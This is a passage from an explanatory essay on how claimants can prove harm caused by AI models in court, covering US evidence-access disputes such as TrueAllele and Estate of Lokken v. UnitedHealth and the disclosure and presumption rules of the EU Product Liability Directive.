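A court has to decide the question that METR could leave open. If the loan applicant can't test the model, she has a refusal letter and a trace that both support the lender. In an American court, where she has the burden of proof, she will probably lose unless she has other evidence.

#### Barriers to evidence

Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in disputes about AI. A claimant must justify her request before the other side has to grant access, but she can't justify it without information that only the other side has. They call the result the privatization of proof. Claimants may lack access to the model, data, documentation and logs, as well as the expertise, computing power and infrastructure to use them. The problem is worse when a provider outside the lawsuit controls the model.

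Defendants asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples, in 24 criminal proceedings, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court thought that published descriptions and studies were enough for the defence. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered access and pointed out that the program's own developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The defence could also cite a similar program whose source code had revealed an undocumented design choice, which later turned out to exaggerate the likelihood of guilt.

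Those refusals concerned source code, which a re-run test doesn't require. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so a judge can ask what access would be enough to prove the point in dispute. The loan applicant needs to submit versions of her own form and see the answers, which wouldn't reveal the model's weights or training data. The computing for 800 short runs would probably cost less than an hour of a lawyer's time.

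For harder disputes, Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test. The judge first asks whether the claimant needs more access to prove her claim, and whether she could prove it with the access the other side has. The judge then divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk to the company. This ratio must be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. Finally, the company may offer an alternative that would serve the claimant equally well, or let the fact-finder draw an unfavourable conclusion instead of granting access.

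The minimum is the most useful part of the proposal. For a hiring discrimination claim, Cen and colleagues suggest that it might consist of the employer's prompt, a sample of applications and the ability to query the system, which is close to what a re-run test requires. The ratio is less convincing because it measures benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access elsewhere, which may have little to do with how much the claimant could prove with that access. Judges would also have to put a figure on the risk of a trade secret leaking.

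Some claimants can sue over something easier to prove than the cause of a model's output. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients alleged that the insurer had used an algorithm to overrule their doctors about care after they left hospital. The insurer replied that the tool was only a guide. The claim for breach of contract went ahead because the insurer had promised in its policies that physicians would make these decisions. The patients could therefore argue that it had broken that promise, whatever had caused the algorithm's output.

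American law has ways to ease the burden of proof. An earlier draft by Cen and colleagues mentions *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which helps a claimant who has no direct evidence when the defendant is better placed to explain what happened. It developed for accidents that don't normally happen without negligence. A refused loan is different because careful lenders routinely refuse loans too.

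#### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law sometimes makes the company bear the loss when evidence is missing. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software. According to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the previous rules.

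The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains. But Articles 9 and 10 make this easier:

| Situation | What the court does |
|---|---|
| The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible | Orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate (Article 9) |
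| The defendant doesn't disclose it | Presumes that the product was defective (Article 10(2)) |
| The product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | Presumes that the defect caused the damage (Article 10(3)) |
| Despite disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Presumes the defect, the causal link or both (Article 10(4)) |

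The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a patient is injured when a model sets the wrong dose on her insulin pump, and the stored trace attributes the dose to a faulty glucose reading. If the manufacturer withholds its logs after a court orders their disclosure, the court presumes a defect. If it discloses everything it still has but has deleted the model, so nobody can re-run the case, the patient may be able to rely on Article 10(4). She would then have to show only that a defect and a causal link are likely. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to keep old versions of its models, since re-runs could help it rebut the presumptions.

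None of this would help the owner of the repair business. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the directive covers damage to natural persons. Article 6 limits that to death, injury, and damage to property or data, excluding property and data used only for business. A refused loan is a purely financial loss, and according to its preamble, the directive creates no liability for such losses or for discrimination. In 2022, the European Commission proposed making other legal claims about AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

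EU discrimination law would be more useful to her. Under Article 8 of the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was none. Figures showing many more refusals in districts where ethnic minorities live might be enough to shift the burden. The lender would then need evidence that ethnicity played no part, and a trace it could not test would be weak evidence.
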